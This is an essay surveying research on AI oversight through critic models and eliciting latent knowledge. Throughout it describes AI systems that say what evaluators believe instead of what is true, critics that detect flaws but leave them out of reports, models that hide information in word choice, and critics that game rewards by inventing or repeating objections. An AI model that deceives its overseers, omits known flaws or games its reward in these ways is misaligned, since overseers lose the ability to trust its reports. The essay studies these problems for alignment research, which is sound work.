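The AlphaFold comparison is an intuition, and nobody has measured the gap it describes. Christiano and colleagues use a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a case in which it fails. The case only has to be possible, not likely. They concede in a note that somebody might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, which would defeat their counterexample. They study the worst case because a method that works on human-level AI may break down soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. This is a good reason to look for a stronger method, but it doesn't show how often honest assistants would miss something today.

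Tom McGrath thought that much of the later work on ELK had reinvented existing methods, and that it would be better to try to extract new scientific knowledge from models such as AlphaFold. This would also test the premise that the assistants are far behind. If people could easily learn what AlphaFold has learned, the gap would be much smaller than assumed.

The limit on cost depends on incentives. An overseer who could afford the full $2 billion might get assistants that notice the theft, and a government could in principle require every developer to pay for them. Christiano and colleagues worry that someone would deploy the cheaper system anyway. Developers could also refuse to build systems that choose plans nobody understands, but they will have strong incentives to build such systems if they work very well.

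Assistants might also catch up faster by studying the finished predictor than by rediscovering what it learned. The report compares this to aliens giving us the code of a simulation that contains our world. Working out the simulation's rules from scratch might take tens of thousands of years, but with the code, people might need only a few years to match its parts to familiar objects. By the same reasoning, a separate critic that can examine the corrected system's internals has an advantage over one that reads only its work. The critic would still need a way to tell a correct match from one that only looks correct, which the report does not provide.

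The argument also assumes that the system "knows" about the theft in a sense that allows people to ask about it. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, so they informally ask whether some feature of the network's computation reliably tracks the fact, and whether the network predicts well because of it. A stolen diamond passes this test easily, but other cases are harder. Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers believe in miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because that is the overseers' name for whatever causes such outbreaks. If someone poisoned all ten, it should say that there was no miasma. But Christiano and colleagues consider the idea of miasma too vague to count a wrong answer about it as a clear failure. A weakness in a legal argument or a research plan may be just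 as vague, and the system that wrote it may have no internal feature that tracks the weakness.

### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

Since both reporters can earn the same score, Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in how they work. The human simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the situation to answer even one question, while the direct translator only looks something up in the predictor's network. Developers could therefore penalise slow reporters. This fails if the network is so large that the lookup takes longer than imitating a person.

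In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal could win if none of the counterexamples published so far defeated it. ARC then described new counterexamples that defeated the main types of proposal.

One proposal is to penalise jumps in the system's answers when the world has barely changed. In a series of thefts, for example, a screen goes up in front of the camera faster each time, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answers barely change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". To penalise such jumps, developers would need to measure how little the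 world had changed. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters what it stores but greatly changes what the sentence means.

Many entrants proposed adding a second AI that would read the reporter's answers and try to infer the predictor's internal state. The reporter would earn a reward for helping it. Truthful answers about hidden thefts should help more than guesses about what people believe. However, a dishonest reporter could encode the same information in its choice of words or in invented answers to questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The second AI would then succeed at its task while people learned nothing true.

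Christiano and colleagues report that Christiano gave about a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard.

### A theorem about perfect feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) formalizes the problem of the two reporters using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show how variables, decisions and rewards affect one another. In one example, an AI says whether a piece of code is correct, and a human engineer evaluates its answer. Let Y be whether the code is correct, D the AI's answer and E the engineer's best guess. The AI earns a reward of 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise.

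An answer is truthful if D = Y. It is honest if it is the value of Y that the AI considers most probable, given what it observes:

Pr(Y = D | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y | observations) for every possible value y,

where the probabilities come from the AI's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts the linesmen and repeats their mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an AI that is capable enough and has enough information. Developers could then encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, but only if they can recognise which answers are true.

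This fails if the engineer makes predictable mistakes. If the engineer always overlooks a certain kind of bug, the AI earns more by calling such code correct. One of the theorems states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every AI that performs optimally will say what the evaluator thinks, even when the AI believes something else. Friedl and colleagues call such an AI an evaluation simulator, which generalizes the human simulator to any kind of evaluator. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the AI cannot predict them.

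The main theorem concerns an engineer who makes no mistakes during training but would make some on harder code. During training, an AI that aims to say what is true gives the same answers as one that aims to say what the engineer thinks (an evaluation simulator), and both earn the maximum reward. Their answers differ on the harder code. A training method that doesn't favor either of two AIs that perform equally well in training may produce the evaluation simulator.

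The theorem does not show how likely this is, and its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training may favour honest models for some other reason, and experiments on self-reports and internal readings can help to establish whether it does. The result covers only training that depends on the model's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that look inside the model. Friedl and colleagues do not offer a solution to ELK. They also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they do not address whether assistants can feasibly match what a system has learned.

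Critics can help with only part of this problem. The evaluator in the theorems can be an engineer working with critics, and good critics would reduce the engineer's mistakes during training. But the main theorem still applies if the engineer and the critics together would be wrong about some case outside training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, with the quality as part of its input, and then asking it in deployment for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. For this to work, the model has to generalise correctly to an evaluator better than any used in training.

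### What critics can still do

Christiano still saw value in critics. Commenting on OpenAI's critique models in 2022, he said that using AI to help people notice subtle problems with AI behaviour was a critical step in the most realistic plans at the time for aligning powerful systems. He thought the models' critiques helped people a little, but that the work did not yet convincingly show that the approach would succeed in practice.

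Christiano and colleagues also propose using critics to help train the reporter. A critic could point out how a person's label might be wrong, so that the person withholds judgement instead of penalising an honest answer. They expect this to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will believe. If they had to manage a powerful system at short notice, they would push debate and similar methods as far as possible to improve people's understanding. They would also train many different reporters and treat a plan as problematic if any of them reported tampering. They imagine combining debate with elicitation, so that two AI systems debate a decision and each supports its predictions by questioning the predictor.

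## The case that a critic only moves the problem

A critic is also a model, and it may detect a flaw without reporting it. Suppose a company has one AI system draft a contract and another review it. The reviewer lists two vague phrases. It also detects that a clause on page 40 cancels one on page 3, but the people who rated its earlier reviews disliked objections they could not follow, so it has learned to leave such objections out. The company reads a short list of minor faults and signs. A third system could check the review, but it might leave things out too.

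This is why some people doubt that choosing between a separate critic and the corrected system solves much of the problem. The difficulty is more serious if critics often fail to report flaws they can detect, and less serious if a critic's report is easier to check than the original work.

### Three abilities on one scale

Saunders and colleagues measured the discriminator-critique gap by comparing one model's abilities to write an answer (generation), detect a flaw (discrimination) and describe it (critique).

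To compare the abilities on one scale, the researchers used a method called best-of-2, which measures how much each ability helps to choose between two answers the model wrote to the same question. The baseline for generation is the average quality of a single answer. For discrimination, the model keeps the answer that is less likely to be flawed according to its yes-or-no score. For critique, the model criticises both answers, a person judges whether each criticism is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious valid criticism is kept.

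Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. If it answers twice, both answers are right 36% of the time, both are wrong 16% of the time, and one of each comes up 48% of the time. Choosing between the answers affects the result only in the mixed pairs, so a perfect chooser would be right 84% of the time. If choosing by discrimination gives the right answer in three quarters of the mixed pairs, the final answer is right 36 + 36 = 72% of the time. If choosing by critique gives the right answer in two thirds of them, the final answer is right 36 + 32 = 68% of the time, which makes the discriminator-critique gap 4 percentage points.

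Summaries are not simply right or wrong, so people rated them or compared them in pairs. Best-of-2 has two advantages over counting how many flaws a model detects. Raw detection rates are hard to compare between models because stronger models write fewer flawed answers. Best-of-2 also compares two answers to the same question, so a model can't score well just by recognising which questions are hard.

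The results varied by task:

| Task | What a critique has to name | Discriminator-critique gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | Any flaw in the summary | Positive |
| 3-SAT | A clause that is false | Positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Negative |
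| Answering exam questions about a passage | A wrongly answered question and its right answer | Negative |

For summaries, the gap between discrimination and critique stayed about the same as models became more capable. On most of the artificial tasks it may have shrunk in larger models, but on the exam questions it tended to grow. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task and that it was unclear whether anyone could close it in general.

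### What the gap does and does not measure

A negative gap is puzzling, because a model that can name a flaw should also be able to tell that there is one. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the checking step explains it. Suppose a model has added the same two numbers twice and got one sum right, but does not know which. It guesses at a wrong digit in each sum. The checking program rejects the objection to the correct sum and confirms the objection to the wrong one if the model guessed the right digit. The method then keeps the correct sum, although the model did not know it was correct. The checker does not help the model with discrimination. Saunders and colleagues did not test this explanation by removing the checker on these tasks.

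For summaries, the model's own yes-or-no score worked better than a human checker using critiques. People chose better when they saw eight critiques of each summary instead of one, but they still seemed to fall short of the model's score.

In another test, the model had to distinguish honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. Its yes-or-no score separated them better than a score based on its best critique, no matter how many critiques it generated. One reason may be that the model favored petty criticisms over serious ones. In one published sample, all five critiques of a summary of Mike Pompeo's views about human rights concern the misspelling of "principles" as "principals".

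But a positive gap does not prove that the model has found a specific flaw and left it unreported. A discriminator might recognise a writer's style and have learned that this writer makes many mistakes, so it could be right to distrust the summary without knowing what was wrong with it. Similarly, most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a certain photograph of a cat does not show a dog. If a model's knowledge is of this kind, changing its incentives won't produce an explanation. Saunders and colleagues accept that their approach cannot expose flaws that a model is unable to put into words, and think this may be a core difficulty of alignment.

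The human judgements were uncertain too. People agreed only about 75% of the time on which of two summaries or two critiques was better, and they may systematically miss certain flaws.

No later study seems to have repeated the best-of-2 comparison on newer models, so it is unknown whether the gap for summaries persists. Several studies have measured similar gaps. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes several gaps between producing an answer and verifying one, such as the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that models gave to the same candidate answers when generating and when verifying, and its training method narrowed the difference by 31.8% on average. These comparisons do not cover the ability to say what is wrong with an answer.

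*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It gave them questions with planted flaws, such as an anatomy question paired with a geometric diagram. On average, five models left 46% of the flaws they had noted in their reasoning out of their final responses, ranging from 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision. The models had already put these flaws into words, so an inability to articulate them does not explain the omissions. But this is only indirect evidence about critics, because nobody had asked the models for criticism and the flaws were in the user's question, not in an AI system's work. A response that corrected a flaw without mentioning it also counted as an omission.

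Models may also describe a flaw too poorly for the description to be useful. *DistressBench* (2026) tested replies to people in crisis. Given the grading criterion, models failed to tell adequate text from inadequate text in only 4.1% of cases. Yet when they were given their own account of what a reply lacked, the resulting reply met the criterion only 53.2% of the time. When their replies had left out practical resources, models argued 39.4% of the time that the omission was right.

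### A critic reports what its reward pays for

Saunders and colleagues trained their critics to imitate criticism written by people. Later researchers have mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a critic tries out many reports and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Training a critic is therefore a form of elicitation, because the reward determines which parts of the critic's knowledge reach the overseer.

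A simple reward can quickly teach a critic the wrong behaviour. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a critic was rewarded for each human criticism that its own list covered, and it learned to write far too many criticisms. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalised criticisms with no human counterpart, but late in training the critic began to repeat identical points. They then had to instruct the model comparing the two lists to check for repetition first.

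A critic can instead be rewarded for its effect on the work. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Critique-RL*, using two models that started from the same base model. The actor solves a mathematics problem, the critic says whether the solution is right and gives feedback, and the actor revises its answer. Xi and colleagues first tried rewards that depended only on the actor's answers.

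Two of these rewards were based on whether the revised answer was correct or improved on the original. They made the critic too conservative, so it preserved correct answers but corrected few wrong ones. A third reward, which gave 1 point when a wrong answer became right and 0.2 when a right answer stayed right, made the critic too aggressive. In each case the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

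A critic can earn reward without good judgement. Suppose the actor gets 66 of 100 problems right. If the reward is the number of correct final answers, a critic that approves everything earns 66 points. Under the third reward, it earns only 0.2 × 66 = 13.2 points. Suppose instead that a critic objects to everything, which leads the actor to fix 15 wrong answers and spoil 20 right ones. This critic earns 15 + 0.2 × 46 = 24.2 points under the third reward, although only 61 answers are now correct.

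Xi and colleagues solved the problem by training the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic was rewarded only for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. In the second, it also received a reward based on the revised answer, while a penalty kept it close to the first-stage critic. On competition problems in the MATH dataset, the smaller of their two main critics judged 82.8% of answers correctly, compared with 66.5% for a critic trained only by imitation. The actor's accuracy was 36.9% without a critic, 44.2% with the imitation-trained critic and 48.6% with the new one. When they removed the parts of the second stage that protect judgement, the critic's accuracy at judging answers fell to 77.7%.

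The other critics also did better when a checker identified the wrong answers for them. They could evidently give useful feedback, but they could not detect when it was needed. Saunders and colleagues had found something similar on their exam questions, where models could name the wrong answer more easily than they could detect whether there was one.

When a critic is rewarded for persuading a judge, the judge's weaknesses affect the critic's training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a side experiment in which one debater, Bob, assessed solutions from a fixed opponent. Bob was rewarded either for judging the solution correctly or for getting an AI judge to reach the correct verdict. Bob improved only slowly with the second reward, and the paper suggests that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its mind. If a judge ignores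 good objections, training does little to reward a critic for making them.

All these methods for improving judgement rely on someone knowing the right answers, and so does a method meant for overseers who are weaker than the system they supervise. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticise a larger one, which then revised its answers. They kept a critique for training only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a relevance check. They then trained the larger model to answer, without seeing the critique, as it would have after seeing it.

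Its average score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 61.6% to 68.7%, and its score on a set of hard science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7%. But the filter can't work on tasks where nobody can tell whether the revised answer is correct. Filtering matters because misleading critiques do damage. Jin and colleagues had the larger model attempt each of the hardest science questions 16 times and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. The model solved 83.8% alone, 90.4% with the small model's critiques, and 83.3% with critiques chosen because they had turned right answers into wrong ones.

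### Who checks the critic

Saunders and colleagues suggested training critics of critics as a next step. This helps only if each level is easier to judge than the one below. If it is, a person who cannot check a proof might still be able to check a criticism of a criticism of it.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. Some participants answered a question, others compared two answers and gave their own verdict, and others compared two of those comparisons. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for answers to 82.5% for critiques, 90.6% for critiques of critiques and 93.8% one level higher. Each step took about 15 minutes. Because higher levels build on more people's work, the study also compared the highest level with a majority vote among answers that required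 the same total effort. The vote was 85.9% accurate.

The gains were less consistent when people judged chains of criticism written by AI. Participants did better with the chains than without them, but in three of four comparisons they were less accurate at the third level of criticism than at the second.

AI systems that criticised their own criticism mostly failed to improve. When one of two answers was right and the other wrong, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when criticising the answers and 52.3% two levels higher, when criticising critiques of critiques. When both answers were wrong, it was right about 1% of the time. Each level mostly repeated whatever the answers agreed on. An earlier benchmark, *CriticEval* (2024), also found that models were worse at judging critiques than at judging answers. These were fairly small or early models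 with no special training for the task.

Later work shows that a model can be trained to usefully check a critic. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic of mathematical proofs, called a verifier, that lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The critic's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and an expert's, so it could get full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if it invented the flaws it listed. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Experts supplied the training examples for this model too.

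Shao and colleagues then multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating of its report, so inventing flaws lowered the reward. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. Because the second model produced the ratings, the verifier may partly have learned to write reports that this model rates highly. The later labelling of new proofs is better evidence. The verifier wrote several reports on each proof, and the second model checked every reported flaw several times. A proof passed if these checks confirmed none of the reported flaws. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling, and they found that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

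They also found that models could check a reported flaw more easily than find one, contrary to the *CriticEval* result, so the regress does not have to continue forever, at least in mathematics. But the second model checks only what the verifier reports, so it can catch an invented flaw but not one the verifier detected and left out. Shao and colleagues deal with omissions by sampling many reports. That works if the verifier sometimes mentions the flaw, but not if it has been trained never to mention it.

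A critic may need only a few known answers to stay reliable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when an evaluator answered questions about its solutions favourably. Its accuracy improved at first, but after long training the model learned to get favourable answers for wrong solutions, and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. But those problems were similar to the other 99%, whereas for work that no person can check, the known answers would have to come from easier work.

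### When the moved problem is easier

Moving the problem to a critic may still be worthwhile if it is easier to solve there. A critic has a narrower task than the system it checks, because it does not have to produce good work or even give a complete verdict. Jin and colleagues' small critics only had to point the larger model in a useful direction. One of them solved 40% of 60 competition problems by itself, yet its criticism raised a stronger model's first-attempt score from 71.7% to 75% (from 43 problems to 45).

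A narrow task can also let a critic go beyond what its trainers know. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that nobody has discovered. People label code that contains it as safe, so a discriminator trained on their labels learns to approve that code. A critic trained to make points that people can confirm might still describe the hole, and a programmer could check that it exists. This advantage remains if the critic shares weights with the model that wrote the code, because the programmer can check the point in the same way whichever model made it.

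Developers can also reward a separate critic for finding real flaws even when this lowers the score of the model that did the work. When the proof-writing model in DeepSeekMath-V2 was asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues' procedure starts the proof writer from the verifier's weights, so it probably had much of the ability needed to find them. After they trained it with a reward that gave 24% weight to the accuracy of its self-assessment, it typically identified the real problems in proofs that it could not complete.

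A critic that shares weights with the model it criticises can still have no stake in the work, but this is harder to ensure. If one network both writes and criticises, rewarding it for work that looks good also changes the weights that produce its criticism. Two copies trained separately from a common base, as in Critique-RL, can have separate incentives.

Overseers can also test a critic by planting an error in an AI system's work and checking whether the critic reports it, as OpenAI later did with bugs in code for CriticGPT. Such a test can reveal omissions, which checking only the reported flaws would miss, even though overseers cannot list every error in the system's real work. The test also works when the critic shares the system's weights, but it is then less informative about the errors that matter most. A person or another model has to invent the planted errors, whereas the system's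 own errors come from its weights, and a critic with the same weights may accept them.

A critic that shares weights with the model it critiques cannot know anything that model does not, but it has access to what the model knows, which a separate critic may lack. An overseer who uses a critic with shared weights is already trying to get knowledge from the corrected system itself.

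## What critic models have found and missed

Since 2022, researchers have measured how many flaws critic models find and how many they invent. In an early experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked paid reviewers to list everything wrong with a summary of a long passage. Half of the reviewers for each passage worked alone. The others saw up to eight critiques from a model, sorted by how helpful the model estimated each one to be. They could adopt a critique with one click or edit it first.

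Some of the summaries came from the same model that wrote the critiques. Reviewers criticised 54% of these summaries when working alone and 78% when given the critiques, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. This alone doesn't show that the critiques helped, because a reviewer who sees eight objections may accept a bad one. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers judged 73% of the unaided criticisms and 71% of the aided ones valid, so reviewers found more flaws without becoming noticeably less accurate.

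Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and most of the extra criticisms they made were minor. The test with known flaws used summaries written by people. There was no record of the flaws in the model's own summaries, so nobody can tell how many of its mistakes both the model and the reviewers missed. Larger models criticised their own summaries better than smaller models did, although reviewers found fewer faults in the larger models' summaries.

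### Training a critic on planted bugs

Two years later, OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code that ChatGPT had written. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), both models started from the same weights and were then trained differently, so CriticGPT was a separate critic but closely related to the model it criticised.

McAleese and colleagues trained their critic with reinforcement learning, which requires telling good critiques from bad ones. People find this hard with code, because a critic may make obscure claims or miss a bug that the person judging it also missed. So the researchers paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. They also asked the programmers to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

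Each programmer then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on the programmer's own notes. Since the programmers knew where the bug was, they could easily see which critiques mentioned it. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. By a rough estimate, a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much initial training to miss as few planted bugs.

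Longer critiques catch more bugs, but they also contain more false alarms and trivial complaints. CriticGPT handles this with a search. It generates 28 candidate critiques of each answer and picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + λ × number of passages criticised,

where λ determines how much a longer list counts. Suppose that one critique scores 2.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 1.4 and criticises five. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the short critique wins. With λ = 0.3 they are 2.6 and 2.9, and the long one wins. Developers can change λ without retraining the critic, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training other models.

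In one example from "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs", a user asks for a function that opens files only inside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's code works out the full path of the requested file and checks whether it starts with "/safedir". It accepts /safedir/notes.txt and rejects /home/notes.txt, but it also accepts /safedir_other/secrets.txt, which starts with the same eight characters. CriticGPT pointed out the problem and recommended a function that compares whole directory names. It also mentioned symbolic links, which are entries in one directory that lead to a file somewhere else, but comparing directory names would not stop those.

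A programmer can confirm the main objection in seconds by trying one path. But in the same review, CriticGPT overstated several lesser issues, such as the function opening files only for reading.

### What the critic added to human review

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with programmers who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review. On code with planted bugs, other programmers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On code with natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The 63% figure is a better guide to ordinary work, but it doesn't show whether CriticGPT finds bugs that people miss, because a person had already caught every natural bug in the test.

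In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. Whenever it reported a problem, someone reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

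The comparison is slightly uneven because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had objected to. Some reviewers may also have believed false objections. Still, the critic was useful for choosing which answers to review again, even though about three quarters of its objections did not substantially change the rating.

CriticGPT invented bugs less often than ChatGPT did when asked for the same kind of criticism, but much more often than people did. When programmers received CriticGPT's comments as a first draft, they often deleted comments but less often added any. The resulting critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own and covered serious problems more fully than those programmers wrote alone. Other programmers preferred them to unaided human critiques about 60% of the time.

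This works only if people can recognise a false alarm. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes gave mistaken ratings after reading about bugs that did not exist.

### Where planted bugs mislead

Training on planted bugs also affected which errors CriticGPT looked for. Without the search step, it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's. A developer who tested a critic only on planted bugs would not notice such a gap.

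McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code and mostly bugs that a reviewer could point to in one place. They did not study errors spread over many lines or several files, or agents that work across a whole codebase. They also did not test whether a model trained with the critic's help would write better code, which was the purpose of the project.

On hard programming-competition problems, an early version of the critic did not significantly help reviewers. They saw two programs, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic had used too little computation. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, whereas the critic had made only one attempt at criticising each solution. A critic as capable as the model that wrote the program may therefore still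 fail if it gets much less computation.

Flaws can also be hard to identify when the conclusion is right. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) includes arguments about whether certain programs worked, along with experts' notes on the errors in those arguments. Another expert named the same error as the notes about 60% of the time when the argument reached the wrong verdict, but 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict for a bad reason. The models' performance also dropped sharply in the second case. When experts agree this rarely, it may be unclear what a critic should have reported.

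### Code review by newer models

More recent tests use natural errors in whole software projects. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started with bugs that the developers of open-source Python projects had eventually fixed. They traced each bug to the change that introduced it and asked AI agents to review that change. The best agents, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini and criticised and revised their own reviews before submitting them, found the known bug in about a third of 174 cases. The GPT-5.2 agent found 46% of the high-severity bugs and 27% of the medium-severity ones.

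The projects had accepted all of these changes, so the agents found some bugs that the original developers had missed. But Pereira and colleagues had used a model to remove bugs that it classified as impossible to infer from the code, and the agents might have done worse with those bugs included.

A critic can write useful comments and still miss the important flaws. AI judges rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial code reviewer, as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team reading its comments could easily think the review was thorough.

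The errors that CriticGPT's tests left out are still hard to find. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared eight models with human reviewers on 350 proposed code changes. When the models saw only the changed lines, they raised 15–31% of the issues that people had raised. All eight did worse when they also saw the surrounding code, apparently because the extra information made it harder to find what mattered. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), reviewing systems also missed many defects when the evidence was spread over several rounds of discussion and revision.

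*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment with newer models. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. The models had access to the whole codebase and could write and run their own tests. All 90 patches had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before giving a verdict.

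| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all three models and all three settings, the reviewers rejected wrong patches in 205 of 495 reviews (41%) and correct patches in 27 of 315 (9%). When they rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the defect that a stricter test had exposed, so they were not just guessing. Most of their false alarms were about behaviour that the project's official fix shares.

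A false-alarm rate of 9% matters more when most patches are correct. Shen and colleagues found that the stricter tests reject about one in six of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests. At that rate, 167 out of 1,000 such patches would be wrong. At the average rates above, the reviewers would reject 69 of these and 71 of the 833 correct patches. About half of all rejections would be false alarms, and 11% of the accepted patches would still be wrong, compared with 17% without review.

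The true error rates are uncertain. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so a reviewer could reasonably accept them. Without those patches, the experiment no longer clearly shows that more effort helps. The sample also leaves out the more obvious mistakes that ordinary tests catch, and critics would probably find a larger share of those.

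### Errors in proofs

A long mathematical proof can be hard for a critic to follow, even though the whole argument is supposed to be on the page. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite proofs as small blocks, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and then check every block separately. In one solution to an olympiad problem, an early step shows that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later step uses this to conclude that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement and not the second. The mistake is much easier to see when the two statements are side by side.

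To test the method on natural errors, Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected specific mistakes, and ran a fairly small model, GPT-5.4 mini, on them. Even after eight runs, the model missed about 40% of the 109 known errors, whether it worked block by block or read the paper directly. It also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may have been real, since the authors had not necessarily found or disclosed every mistake.

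False alarms are easier to count in a smaller test with 16 AI-written proofs of research problems. Mathematicians had refereed these proofs and found 24 errors. In a single run, the stronger GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors by reading the proofs directly and 66% by checking blocks, a difference of about three errors. With either method, roughly a quarter of the objections did not match anything the referees had found. More runs raised the share of errors found by the block method to 71%. But each additional run can only add objections, so more runs also tend to produce more false alarms.

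Models differ greatly in how they balance missed errors against false alarms. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, while Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251 invalid proofs and rejected only 17 valid ones. GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning errors when writing proofs but overlooked many such errors when checking proofs.

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 valid proofs in a set of simple logic proofs. Such a critic would be useless even if it caught every error, because it would reject valid and flawed proofs alike. On the same set, Gemini 3.1 accepted none of the 53 flawed proofs.

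Requiring a critic to confirm its objections can reduce both missed flaws and unfounded objections. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an agent checked 21 research-level proofs step by step and tested each suspected flaw before reporting it. It found the fatal error in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. Because the other three relied on unstated conventions, it did not accept them. Three ordinary procedures passed flawed proofs repeatedly and raised pedantic objections to valid ones. Twenty-one proofs are too few to show how well the stricter procedure works in general.

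Critics could also check whether a formal statement matches what people meant, which Lean cannot do. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this with two models, both found most of the faulty statements but also flagged many sound ones, so people had to sort through the results. The models were good at detecting explicit mismatches, such as a wrong definition, but less reliable at judging whether the Lean version preserved the mathematical meaning.

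### Errors in research papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) concentrated on objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, rather than on matters of judgement. One copy of GPT-5 listed possible mistakes and another tried to remove the false alarms. The researchers examined 316 of the possible mistakes that remained and confirmed 263 (83%).

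To estimate how much the system missed, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the system found 60% of the errors. The 83% figure is for natural errors, and CriticGPT's results are a reason to doubt that the system would also find 60% of those.

Catching one of the confirmed mistakes required knowledge from outside the paper. The paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs of items, but the dataset has about 0.3 million. The system had no search tool, so it must have learned the correct figure in training. A separate critic can evidently supply a fact that the writer lacked or got wrong, if the critic happens to know it.

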